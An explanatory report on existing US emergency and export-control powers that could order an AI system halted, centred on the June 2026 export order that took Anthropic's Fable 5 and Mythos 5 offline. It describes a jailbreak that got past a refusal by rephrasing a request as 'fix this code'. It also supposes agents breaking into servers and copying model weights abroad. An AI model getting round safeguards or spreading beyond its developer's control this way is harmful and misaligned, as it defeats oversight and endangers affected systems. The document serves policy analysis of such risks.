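# Existing government emergency powers that could be used to order an AI system halted

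## What an emergency power is, and what halting an AI system involves

Emergency powers are legal authorities that let officials act faster or more widely than ordinary law allows once a stated kind of danger exists. Legislatures have written them for wars, sanctions, shortages, power cuts and cyberattacks, but no country appears to have written one for stopping a dangerous AI system. California's government proposed such a power in November 2026, but the state does not have it yet, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A government that wanted to stop an AI system quickly would have to use a law made for something else and identify what it needed to physically stop.

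The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, says emergency powers are meant to temporarily boost the executive's power during crises that move too fast for Congress. *National Emergency Powers* (2021), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress, breaks the idea of an emergency into four parts. An emergency is sudden and of unknown duration, it threatens life or well-being, somebody has to perceive it, and it calls for immediate action that no existing rule quite foresaw. The need for somebody to perceive the emergency is awkward for AI. Anyone can see a flood, but the danger of an AI model may show up only in test results that the developer and a handful of officials have read, and they may interpret those results differently.

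### Emergency powers, ordinary rules and requests

A US agency normally regulates by publishing a draft rule, taking public comments and then applying the final rule to every company of a given kind. An emergency power lets an official skip some or all of these steps and issue an order that binds a single company immediately.

The distinction between emergency and ordinary powers is not always clear. The US Commerce Department can send a company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes an export-license requirement at once. As the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the letter spares the department the delay of public rulemaking. It needs no declared emergency, because Congress made export control a permanent part of the law, but its effect on the company is nearly the same as that of an emergency order.

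Congress has passed two sorts of emergency statute. Some are always available, and the Congressional Research Service gives the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, as an example. Others provide standby powers, which the president can use only after declaring a national emergency. The Brennan Center counts 123 of these. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, sets out the procedure for using them. The proclamation goes to Congress and into the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and must name the legal provisions that the president means to use. It lapses after a year unless the president continues it. Congress can end it sooner, but the Congressional Research Service records that Congress tried and failed to end President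 Trump's emergency at the southern border.

A request is not legally binding. Officials can make one by phone, without a statute or a declared danger. A company that declines breaks no law, though both sides may know that the government could then use a binding power. By the US government's account, its June 2026 order against the AI developer Anthropic came about in roughly this way. Officials asked the company to fix or withdraw a model, it refused, and an export-control letter followed, according to Rozenshtein.

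Before that letter, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* whether US officials could use existing statutes to track and license AI hardware, the creation of advanced models and their release. Their short answer was no, and a full regime would almost certainly need new legislation. A single halt requires authority over only one company on one day, with no licensing system, so their answer does not settle whether existing statutes would allow one.

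### What a halt order could command

A halt order is a binding government command to stop running an AI system, stop training it, or stop making it available to some or all users. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, separate three activities that authorities may need to restrict: training, inference (running a trained model) and post-training (further work that improves a model after its main training). Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, an order against training it comes too late, so officials have to restrict inference.

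The mildest order cuts off only some users. Its addressee, the person or company that the order binds, would be the developer, which must be able to tell its users apart. The June 2026 letter barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, but the company had no reliable way to sort customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

An order to withdraw a service ends all outside users' access to the model. The developer can carry out the order itself. If it refuses, officials could turn to the cloud company whose servers run the model, or to telecoms carriers, which can block a service inside one country. None of these steps deletes the weights, so the model can be switched back on.

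An order to stop a training run would go to the developer or to whoever operates the data center. Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, so a stopped run leaves behind a partly trained model that may already be quite capable. An official might therefore also want an order covering the weights. It would bind anyone who holds a copy, which could include the developer, a host that stores backups, or a customer with a license. It could require them to lock the weights away so that nobody can copy or run them, or to delete them. Deletion is the only one of these measures that can't be undone, which makes it attractive when a model is known to be very dangerous but hard to justify when the danger is only suspected.

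The last two acts affect machines regardless of what they are running. A telecoms carrier, a host or the owner can disconnect a machine from the network, which stops a program on it from reaching anyone else but does not stop the program from running. A power utility can cut the electricity, which stops everything in the building, including work for customers unrelated to AI. Large data centers tend to keep backup generators, though, so the utility may not be able to shut them down alone.

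Some ways of halting an AI system are much easier to carry out than others. Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to build the capacity for a halt, graded the available techniques by readiness. They see no technological hurdle to restricting AI work at the level of a data center, for instance with kill-switches for its chips. They rate readiness as low for controls that run through software or special chip features, and for controls on consumer computers. They call these grades preliminary, but the pattern makes sense because a large building at a known address is an easier target than many scattered machines.

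### Six questions to ask of any power

Officials choosing among old statutes need to know the same six things about each.

1. *Trigger.* What condition must exist, or what must somebody declare to exist, before anyone may use the power? A war, a foreign threat and a failing power grid are very different conditions, and an AI emergency might meet none of them.
2. *Decider.* Who makes the finding and signs the order? It could be a president, a minister, an agency official or a judge.
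3. *Addressee.* Whom can the order bind? A power over telecoms carriers is of little use against a developer whose model runs in its own building.
4. *Act commanded.* What can the order make the addressee do? Some laws exist to keep factories working, and it takes an argument to turn one of those into a power to make something stop.
5. *Duration.* When does the order end, and who can renew it?
6. *Review.* How can the addressee challenge it? Judicial review is a court's examination of whether an official act was lawful. Because that takes time, interim relief often matters more in practice: a court order that suspends the act, or preserves the existing position, while the case goes on.

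### Why being right about the danger is not enough

The Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a case about keeping steel mills open, is the leading American authority on whether the president can order an AI system halted when the danger is real but no statute authorizes the order.

During the Korean War, after a months-long pay dispute between the steel companies and their workers, the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before it was due to start, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman's order had an answer to nearly all of the six questions, but no statute authorized it. The trigger was his own finding that a stoppage would endanger national defense. Truman made the decision, the companies had to obey Sawyer's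 directions, and the seizure would last until Sawyer judged it no longer necessary.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On April 30 a trial court barred the government from holding the mills, and on the same day an appeals court suspended that ruling. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies on June 2, by six votes to three. The final judgment came 55 days after the order, which is fairly quick for a court but a long time for a company under government control.

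Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Supreme Court that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." He found no such power in either. Two statutes let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions. The government had called the procedure in one of the statutes, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor emergencies. Black also concluded that command of the armed forces did not give the president this power, because settling labor disputes at home was a job for lawmakers.

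Lawyers today rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, which the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* calls the gold standard for analyzing executive power. (The center exists to promote his legacy, but few constitutional lawyers would quarrel with the description.) Jackson sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress:

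- When Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight," where the outcome depends more on events than on theory.
- When the act goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its lowest, and a court can uphold the act only by finding that Congress had no say in the matter.

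Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group because Congress had already set procedures for seizing plants and Truman had used none of them.

In this scheme, a president who orders a halt using a statute is in the first category if the statute covers the order, and the dispute will be over whether it does. Without such a statute, the president is in the second category at best, and could be in the third if a court decided that Congress had already dealt with the matter, for example by writing a procedure that the president skipped.

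The ruling leaves a gap that a president facing a severe AI emergency would surely try to use. Justice Harold Burton, who voted against Truman, noted that the Supreme Court was not dealing with an imminent invasion or a threatened attack and left that situation undecided. Justice Tom Clark, who also voted against Truman, thought the Constitution gives the president extensive authority in a grave emergency, so long as Congress has not prescribed a procedure for it. If AI agents were taking down hospitals, government lawyers would cite both opinions. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, writes that modern presidents have increasingly claimed such inherent powers and that the Supreme Court has given little guidance on them, beyond making clear that Congress can limit them.

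Jackson thought the gap was dangerous. He suspected that the founders had left out a general emergency power because they feared that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies." He pointed to Germany between the wars, where governments suspended basic rights more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler had them suspended permanently. He preferred powers that Congress writes in advance and the president activates when needed, because the public can then read the limits. He noted that Britain had done something similar in both world wars, when Parliament lent its ministers large powers but kept the right to dismiss them.

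### Four test cases

An order to halt an AI system needs a legal basis and a company that can carry it out. Whether the company can do so depends on who holds the weights, where the machines are, and whether it can comply alone. Four cases cover most situations. The first has happened, and the examples for the other three are invented.

A public hosted model runs only on servers that its developer controls or rents. Customers send questions over the internet and get answers back, but the weights never leave those servers, as Rozenshtein points out. This is the easiest kind of model to halt because the developer can end all access by itself. Anthropic did so within hours for its two hosted models in June 2026.

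The internal-model case concerns a model that is still in training or that only its developer uses. For example, a company's researchers might have a new model write most of the code for its successor in a data center the company owns. Here too, a single company controls everything and could comply with an order the same afternoon. But statutes about transactions or communications would be hard to apply, because the company has sold nothing and offers the public no service. Officials may not even know that the model exists. Export controls on the weights might still apply to some of the staff, since US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export.

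In the spreading-agent case, the AI has already spread to machines its developer doesn't control. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out long tasks by itself. Suppose a firm builds agents to probe networks for weak points, and some of them break into other companies' servers and keep running on machines in Germany and Singapore. If the agents still send every step back to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can cut them off, and the case becomes much like the first one. If they have copied the model's weights to those machines, the developer can do almost nothing. Officials would then have to issue orders to many machine owners, hosts and carriers, some of them in countries where a US or British order has no force.

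In the open-weight case, the developer has published the model's weights. Say a company posts a model for free download, and a month later a test shows that it can help to design a pathogen. By then there are copies on university clusters, company servers and home computers in dozens of countries. An order could make the developer take the files down and make domestic cloud companies stop running them, but the copies elsewhere would still work. Barnett and colleagues say that preventing use at this stage becomes very challenging, and they point instead to stopping such models from being trained.

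## The export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an export license before it could give any foreigner its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Although export law is meant to keep things from going abroad, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans. The restrictions lasted 18 days.

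### How export controls can reach an AI model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes US controls on goods, software and know-how that have both civil and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls through the Export Administration Regulations, which require a license from BIS for certain exports.

Under the regulations, an item can be a physical object, software or "technology," which, as Rozenshtein explains, includes any information necessary to develop or use an item that the regulations already cover. A model's weights fit this system fairly well because they are a file that someone can copy and send abroad. The Biden administration wrote a rule that put the weights of advanced models on the control list, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. When Anthropic released Fable a year later, neither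 of its two models needed an export license.

The export regulations treat any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. A foreign person is someone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If a company in Ohio shows the plans for a controlled laser to a Canadian engineer who has no green card, the regulations treat this as an export to Canada, even though the plans never leave Ohio.

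BIS can impose a new license requirement without public rulemaking by sending a company an is-informed letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop US companies from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. The department doesn't publish the letters, and a broader public rule often follows. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was also an is-informed letter, but it covered every foreign national in the world.

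### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic had first released a Mythos model in April 2026, but only to selected organizations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes in software. On June 9 it launched Fable 5, a version for the general public with safeguards against that use. Anthropic had told the government several times that the release was coming and had heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

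Two days later Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, raised a problem. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with the White House about something else, and that officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions gave Cai and Haslett (2026) another version, published in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, in which the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global,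 2026).

On the morning of Friday, June 12, senior officials met to discuss Fable, which they wanted Anthropic to withdraw voluntarily. The two sides disagree about how long the officials tried to persuade the company. One official told Axios that they talked to the company for hours early that day. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. Amodei then took part in three calls with about half a dozen officials. He argued that Amazon had found a way around the safeguards in one specific situation, which was much less serious than a way to disable them entirely. The officials were not persuaded, and Anthropic did not withdraw the model.

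Several news outlets, all relying on anonymous sources, reported that the government had given Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. Axios attributed the claim to a source at Anthropic, who said the call came at 1 p.m. Eastern time and mentioned a "national security threat" without details. Herrera and Nolan cited a source familiar with Anthropic. Duncan, De Vynck and colleagues, in *White House orders Anthropic to take down AI model Fable*, cited two people familiar with the discussions. None of these reports names an official who confirmed the deadline, so it is probable rather than established. If the time in the Axios account is right, the 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived. The deadline would then have applied to the request, which Anthropic could legally refuse, and not to the order.

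Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg published the text on June 16. Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an individual license before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models, including deemed exports, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

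Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it cut off access for all of them, hundreds of millions by its own count. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. The company's other models kept running.

Lutnick seems to have wanted this result. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the call, reported that Amodei told him by phone that evening, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

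### What Amazon's researchers had found

Anthropic and the government agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable to do security-related work that its safeguards should have blocked, or at least that officials believed this had happened. They disagree about how much it mattered.

David Sacks, a presidential adviser who was previously in charge of AI policy at the White House, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it gave users something close to a working cyber weapon. He said that Anthropic refused to fix it and that the export control was a last resort. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof."

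In its statement that night, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the flaws found in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, so it had relied on making jailbreaks narrow or expensive and on monitoring for them.

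The most detailed account of the experiment comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. The researchers took open-source code with known security holes, added new code with holes they had planted, and asked the models to review it for security issues. Fable refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code," and through several manual steps turned the results into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris thought this was ordinary defensive work that should never have led to an export control.

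An attacker could use the trick by asking Fable to fix another company's software, then comparing the repaired version with the original to find the hole. In his post, thezvi grants this but doubts that it helps an attacker more than the same request to an older model. He proposes a test using real software with an unrepaired hole that Mythos can exploit and weaker models can't. Some people would attack it using Fable and the "fix this code" trick, and others would use other models, so that their results could be compared. Such a test would have been far more informative than anything either side made public. The public evidence favors Anthropic on what the demonstration achieved, but it can't rule out that a skilled attacker could push the method further. Officials have not published what the National Security Agency concluded.

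The technical dispute reflects a disagreement about what export controls are for. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches. Under the first, officials consider whether a model gives an adversary anything it can't already get elsewhere, and Anthropic's defense rests on this approach. Under the second, they restrict any model with a sensitive capability, regardless of what else is on the market. Hoefer thinks the second approach is stronger than its critics admit, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. But nearly every advanced model has some sensitive capability, so applying this approach consistently would mean restricting many more models than Fable.

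The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favors limited government, objected that the government left GPT-5.5 alone even though the same technique worked on it. An administration official explained to Axios that no other model had passed the bar that Mythos set. Some observers instead suspected a grudge, since the Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models.

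### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce Department officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, Herrera and Nolan reported. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) notes that the users who lost access included the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and had been evaluating these two.

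On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, two Democrats and two Republicans, wrote to Lutnick with 12 questions, which appear in full in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what legal authority he was relying on, what evidence he had, whether the department had asked for a voluntary pause first, how long it had waited before sending its letter, and who would decide when the models could return. They requested answers by June 26.

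On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the requirement in another letter to Anthropic. The company no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Fable, the model ordinary customers had been using, stayed under the restrictions.

In the June 26 letter, Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had promised in return to cooperate with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" involving the two models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he did not elaborate. Politico had reported on June 18 that the two sides were negotiating a joint framework for judging when a future jailbreak poses a serious danger, and the phrase may refer partly to that. Though vague, a promise to work with the government on "releases" could give officials a good deal of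 influence over when Anthropic ships a model.

On June 30 Lutnick lifted the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes him as saying a license was "no longer required" for either. Lutnick wrote on social media that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. No statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. An executive order President Trump signed shortly before Fable's release set up a voluntary review, with an express disclaimer of any mandatory licensing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Kessler nevertheless told the House committee in July that companies now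 know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

### Was the order lawful?

No court ruled on this before the government lifted the restrictions. The Commerce Department has not published a full legal argument, so outside lawyers have had to reconstruct one from the provisions Lutnick cited and earlier BIS rules.

There is a respectable case for the order. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026), an export attorney, starts from the fact that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology. On this view, a powerful AI model with civil and military uses is the sort of thing the controls exist to govern. Congress also appears to have accepted the deemed-export rule over the years, and is-informed letters are an established tool. Nobody seriously disputes that BIS could require a license before Anthropic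 sent the weights of Mythos to another country. It could probably also stop the company from giving them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. The rest of the order is harder to defend, especially as it applies to customers who only type questions into a website.

One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, the regulation 15 C.F.R. 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses and users in a short list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. He wrote that he feared diversion to such users, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But his order also covered Canadians and Britons, and critics asked how a rule about a few countries could support a ban on nearly everyone. Commerce could answer that diversion is very easy when anyone with an email address can use the service, since a Chinese intelligence officer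 can sign up through a server in Toronto. That is a fair reason for a wide order, but a weaker one for barring Anthropic's own foreign staff, whose identities the company already knows.

The House members also asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding. It's a good question, because the danger officials had described to Anthropic by phone was a jailbreak that could help any hacker.

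The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is the part of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The House members said a later paragraph of the same section requires consultation between agencies and a public notice before the department identifies a technology as emerging. Kessler replied in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He compared is-informed letters with license applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. This comparison accounts for how BIS treats letters in general, but it does not quite answer the members' point about identifying a technology as emerging. The department's better argument is probably based on the word "interim," because an interim control would be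 of little use if every step of the ordinary process had to come first.

The main dispute is over whether using a model through the internet is an export of the model. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and a customer who sends a question never sees the source code or the design. The order can cover foreigners inside the United States only if answering their questions counts as a "release" of technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls that a considerable stretch and cites BIS's earlier positions. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not one. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

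Commerce could respond by citing distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories do this to its models. If enough answers can together reproduce the model's abilities, answering questions might release the model a little at a time.

The Harvard Law Review essay has a good reply to this. The regulations leave object code, which machines run, out of the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it, slowly and with difficulty, to something like the source code that people write and can read. If the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't turn object code into a release, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should do so for an AI model's answers.

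Before the letter's text was public, Rozenshtein suggested another route. Some of a model's answers might be information necessary to develop controlled hacking tools. Those answers would count as "technology," and the user plainly receives them, which would support controlling particular kinds of output. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not specify any controlled item that their answers would help to develop.

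In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. Rozenshtein reads this as a sign that members thought existing law did not cover such use. This is modest evidence, because one chamber's view in 2026 can't settle the meaning of a 2018 statute, and legislators sometimes pass a bill merely to remove doubt. Still, it does not help any claim by the department that it had the power all along. The bill, as Rozenshtein describes it, deals with foreign access, so it would strengthen an order against users abroad but would not obviously reach a foreign student in Boston, let alone an American.

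Section 734.7 of the regulations also excludes published software, meaning software that its owner has widely disseminated. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this is a plausible defense for Anthropic. It seems weaker than that, since the public had used Fable only as a service and nobody outside Anthropic had a copy. But the exception still creates a problem for Commerce. If answering a customer's question counts as releasing the model, then Anthropic had released Fable to the general public days before the letter, which looks a lot like wide dissemination. If it doesn't, there was no release to control. Mythos is different because Anthropic had offered it only to selected organizations.

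Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal, though less than their phrases suggest. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible," but he wrote on June 15, before Bloomberg published the letter, and he already doubted that remote use is an export. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whose 2024 survey looked for existing government powers over frontier AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground." He also raised the First Amendment, since courts have treated published code as protected speech. The order was probably lawful in keeping the weights from foreigners, but probably not in stopping US residents on student or work visas from asking the model questions. The legal case for cutting off customers abroad falls somewhere in between.

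On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models and employs developers in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The suit might have led a court to address these arguments, but the government lifted the restrictions a week later. Congress has also limited judicial review of export controls, so a judge might not have reached them anyway.

### Why Americans lost access too

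ECRA does not let the government stop an American in Ohio from using an American model on a server in Virginia, since nothing goes abroad and no foreign person receives anything. The June order stopped such users only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A developer that checked passports could have complied by cutting off only foreign users.

How much an export order halts therefore depends on how the developer signs up its customers. A bank that runs a model for its own staff could comply easily because it knows who they are, but a company that lets anybody register with an email address has to shut down completely. The partial release of June 26 worked because the government had named the organizations that could have Mythos and had cleared their foreign employees as a group, so nobody needed to check individuals. If some AI companies start to verify nationality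 in response to the shutdown, a letter like Lutnick's will no longer halt their models inside the United States, and the government would need another power to do that.

The order also relied on fear of punishment. Its operative sentence forbids unlicensed exports of the models and leaves the meaning of "export" to the regulations. If answering questions is not an export, Anthropic could have kept both models running for everybody without breaking the order. thezvi makes this point and adds that it would have been "utterly insane" for the company to act on it, which is surely right. A company that risks criminal penalties by disobeying, and only a few weeks of lost sales by complying, will obey even an order it thinks it could beat in court. This may help an official who needs a dangerous model taken offline quickly, but it only works on a company that has a lot to lose and wants to stay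 on good terms with the government.

### A model still inside the company

If a developer is training a model or using it only within the company, an is-informed letter would have a firmer legal basis but a much smaller effect. Some staff work directly with the weights, and giving a foreign employee access to them is probably a release. BIS could therefore require a license for every such employee.

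Training would continue, however. Adjusting a model's weights on a computer in Texas isn't an export, and citizens and permanent residents could keep doing the work. The company knows its employees' immigration status but not its customers', so it could remove the foreign staff without stopping the project. Losing them would hurt, since many researchers at these companies are foreign-born, and it might even make matters worse. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem that worries the government. If an AI system were out of control inside its developer's data center, it would keep running with fewer people to watch it.

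An export order would constrain a developer more if it wanted to train or run the model in a data center abroad. Sending the weights there is an ordinary export, and BIS could forbid it without relying on a legal theory about remote access.

### A model that anyone can download

For open weights, timing matters most. If BIS learned that a company was about to publish a dangerous model, it could send a letter requiring a license to export the weights. Because posting them online would send them to every country at once, the letter would in effect forbid publication. The developer could object that the regulations don't cover published software and that a ban on publishing code restricts speech. But the government would be defending a control on the weights themselves, which is much easier than defending one on access to a website.

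Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy at the White House and the State Department, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that he could not see how the administration could permit an open version of Mythos if one took its approach in the June order at face value. If a jailbreak that gets Fable to repair code is enough for a shutdown, it would be odd to let people download a similar model and remove the safeguards entirely.

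Once a model's weights are published, an export order can do very little. The regulations would probably no longer cover the weights, because they exempt published software, and a letter to the developer would not affect copies already abroad. McGuire also notes that the approach depends on every company with a model this capable being within US jurisdiction and on reasonable terms with the government. A laboratory in China that publishes its own weights meets neither condition, so a letter from the Commerce Department would not take its model offline.

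## Emergency economic powers under IEEPA

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the US president freeze property and forbid transactions in response to a threat from abroad. Presidents use it often, mainly for economic sanctions. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2021 count in which IEEPA was the only or main statute behind 65 of the 71 national emergencies declared since 1976.

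An official who wants to halt an AI model might turn to IEEPA because it covers much more than exports. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on the doubtful idea that answering a foreign customer's question exports the model. IEEPA lets the president forbid people to use property, so an order under it would not depend on what counts as an export. But the threat must come at least in substantial part from abroad, and a foreigner must have an interest in the property. Many dangers from an American company's model would not meet the first condition, and it is unclear how much of the model foreigners have an interest in.

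### How a president makes an IEEPA order

To use IEEPA, the president declares a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 and signs an executive order that invokes IEEPA and describes what is forbidden. One document often does both. A department then fills in the details. For sanctions this is usually the Treasury, whose Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps the lists of people and companies that Americans may not deal with. For technology it has been the Commerce Department.

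In 2020, President Trump used IEEPA against WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payments app with about 19 million regular users in the United States. A federal court in San Francisco set out the dates in *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020). Trump had declared an emergency over foreign technology in May 2019. On August 6, 2020, he signed an order that would forbid transactions related to WeChat after 45 days, and told the Commerce Secretary to decide which transactions it covered. The secretary published the list on September 18, two days before the deadline. Trump did not declare a new emergency for WeChat, but described the order as an additional step against the one he had declared 15 months earlier.

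A president could move much faster, because IEEPA requires no waiting period and the 45 days were Trump's choice. Since 2001, the president has also been able to block property during an investigation. That would help if an AI model's test results were ambiguous and officials wanted it offline while they found out more.

Anyone who willfully violates an order under the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977) faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil penalties can reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The act also protects anyone who complies in good faith from liability, so a cloud company that cut off an AI developer to comply with an order would not owe damages for breach of the hosting contract.

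Congress has less control over the president's use of these powers than the statute's text suggests. He must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and immediately send it a report explaining why he thinks the threat comes from abroad, but he does not need its approval. He can also renew the emergency every year, and presidents routinely do. According to the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

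Congress can end an emergency against the president's wishes only by passing a joint resolution, which he can veto, so in practice it needs two-thirds of both houses. Originally, a vote of both houses was enough, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not overrule the executive this way, and Congress then changed the procedure.

### What the president can forbid

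Section 1702 of title 50 of the US Code lets the president investigate, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit almost anything that people do with property, including acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting it. The president may also block property during an investigation. The person or the property must be subject to US jurisdiction, and a foreign country or foreign national must have "any interest" in the property.

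If a model meets these conditions, IEEPA's power to "prohibit" its "use" is enough to stop people from running it. An order on "holding" or "transfer" could require a company to lock up the weights. An order to delete the model is harder to justify under the statute, because none of its verbs obviously means "destroy."

IEEPA lets the president confiscate property for the government only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only from foreigners who he determines took part or helped, so he could not use this power to take an American developer's model weights. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* reprints a March 2003 order in which President George W. Bush used it to take Iraqi government funds held in the United States.

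### Could a president use it on an American company's model?

No president is known to have tried to use IEEPA to halt an AI system, but government lawyers could argue that the statute's text allows it. They could say that a model is valuable property and that foreigners have an interest in it because they invest in its developer, pay to use it and sometimes own the buildings where it runs. They could also call the threat foreign because foreign hackers and spies could turn the model against the United States. On this reading, the president may forbid anyone under US jurisdiction from using the model until officials think it is safe.

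Investors, customers and data centers abroad may give a foreigner an interest in the property, but they do not show that the danger comes from abroad.

Of the foreign interests in property that could support an IEEPA order, a foreign investor's stake in an AI company would give the government the most power, because the order might cover the whole model and every user. Treasury's sanctions rules usually define an interest as one of any nature, direct or indirect, and SoftBank of Japan is a large investor in OpenAI. But a shareholder owns shares in a company, not its software, and Treasury itself automatically treats a company as blocked only when blocked persons own at least half of it. If a small foreign shareholding were enough, a president who had declared an emergency could give orders about the property of nearly every large company in America. Judges unwilling to accept that result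 could rely on the difference between owning shares in a company and owning its assets.

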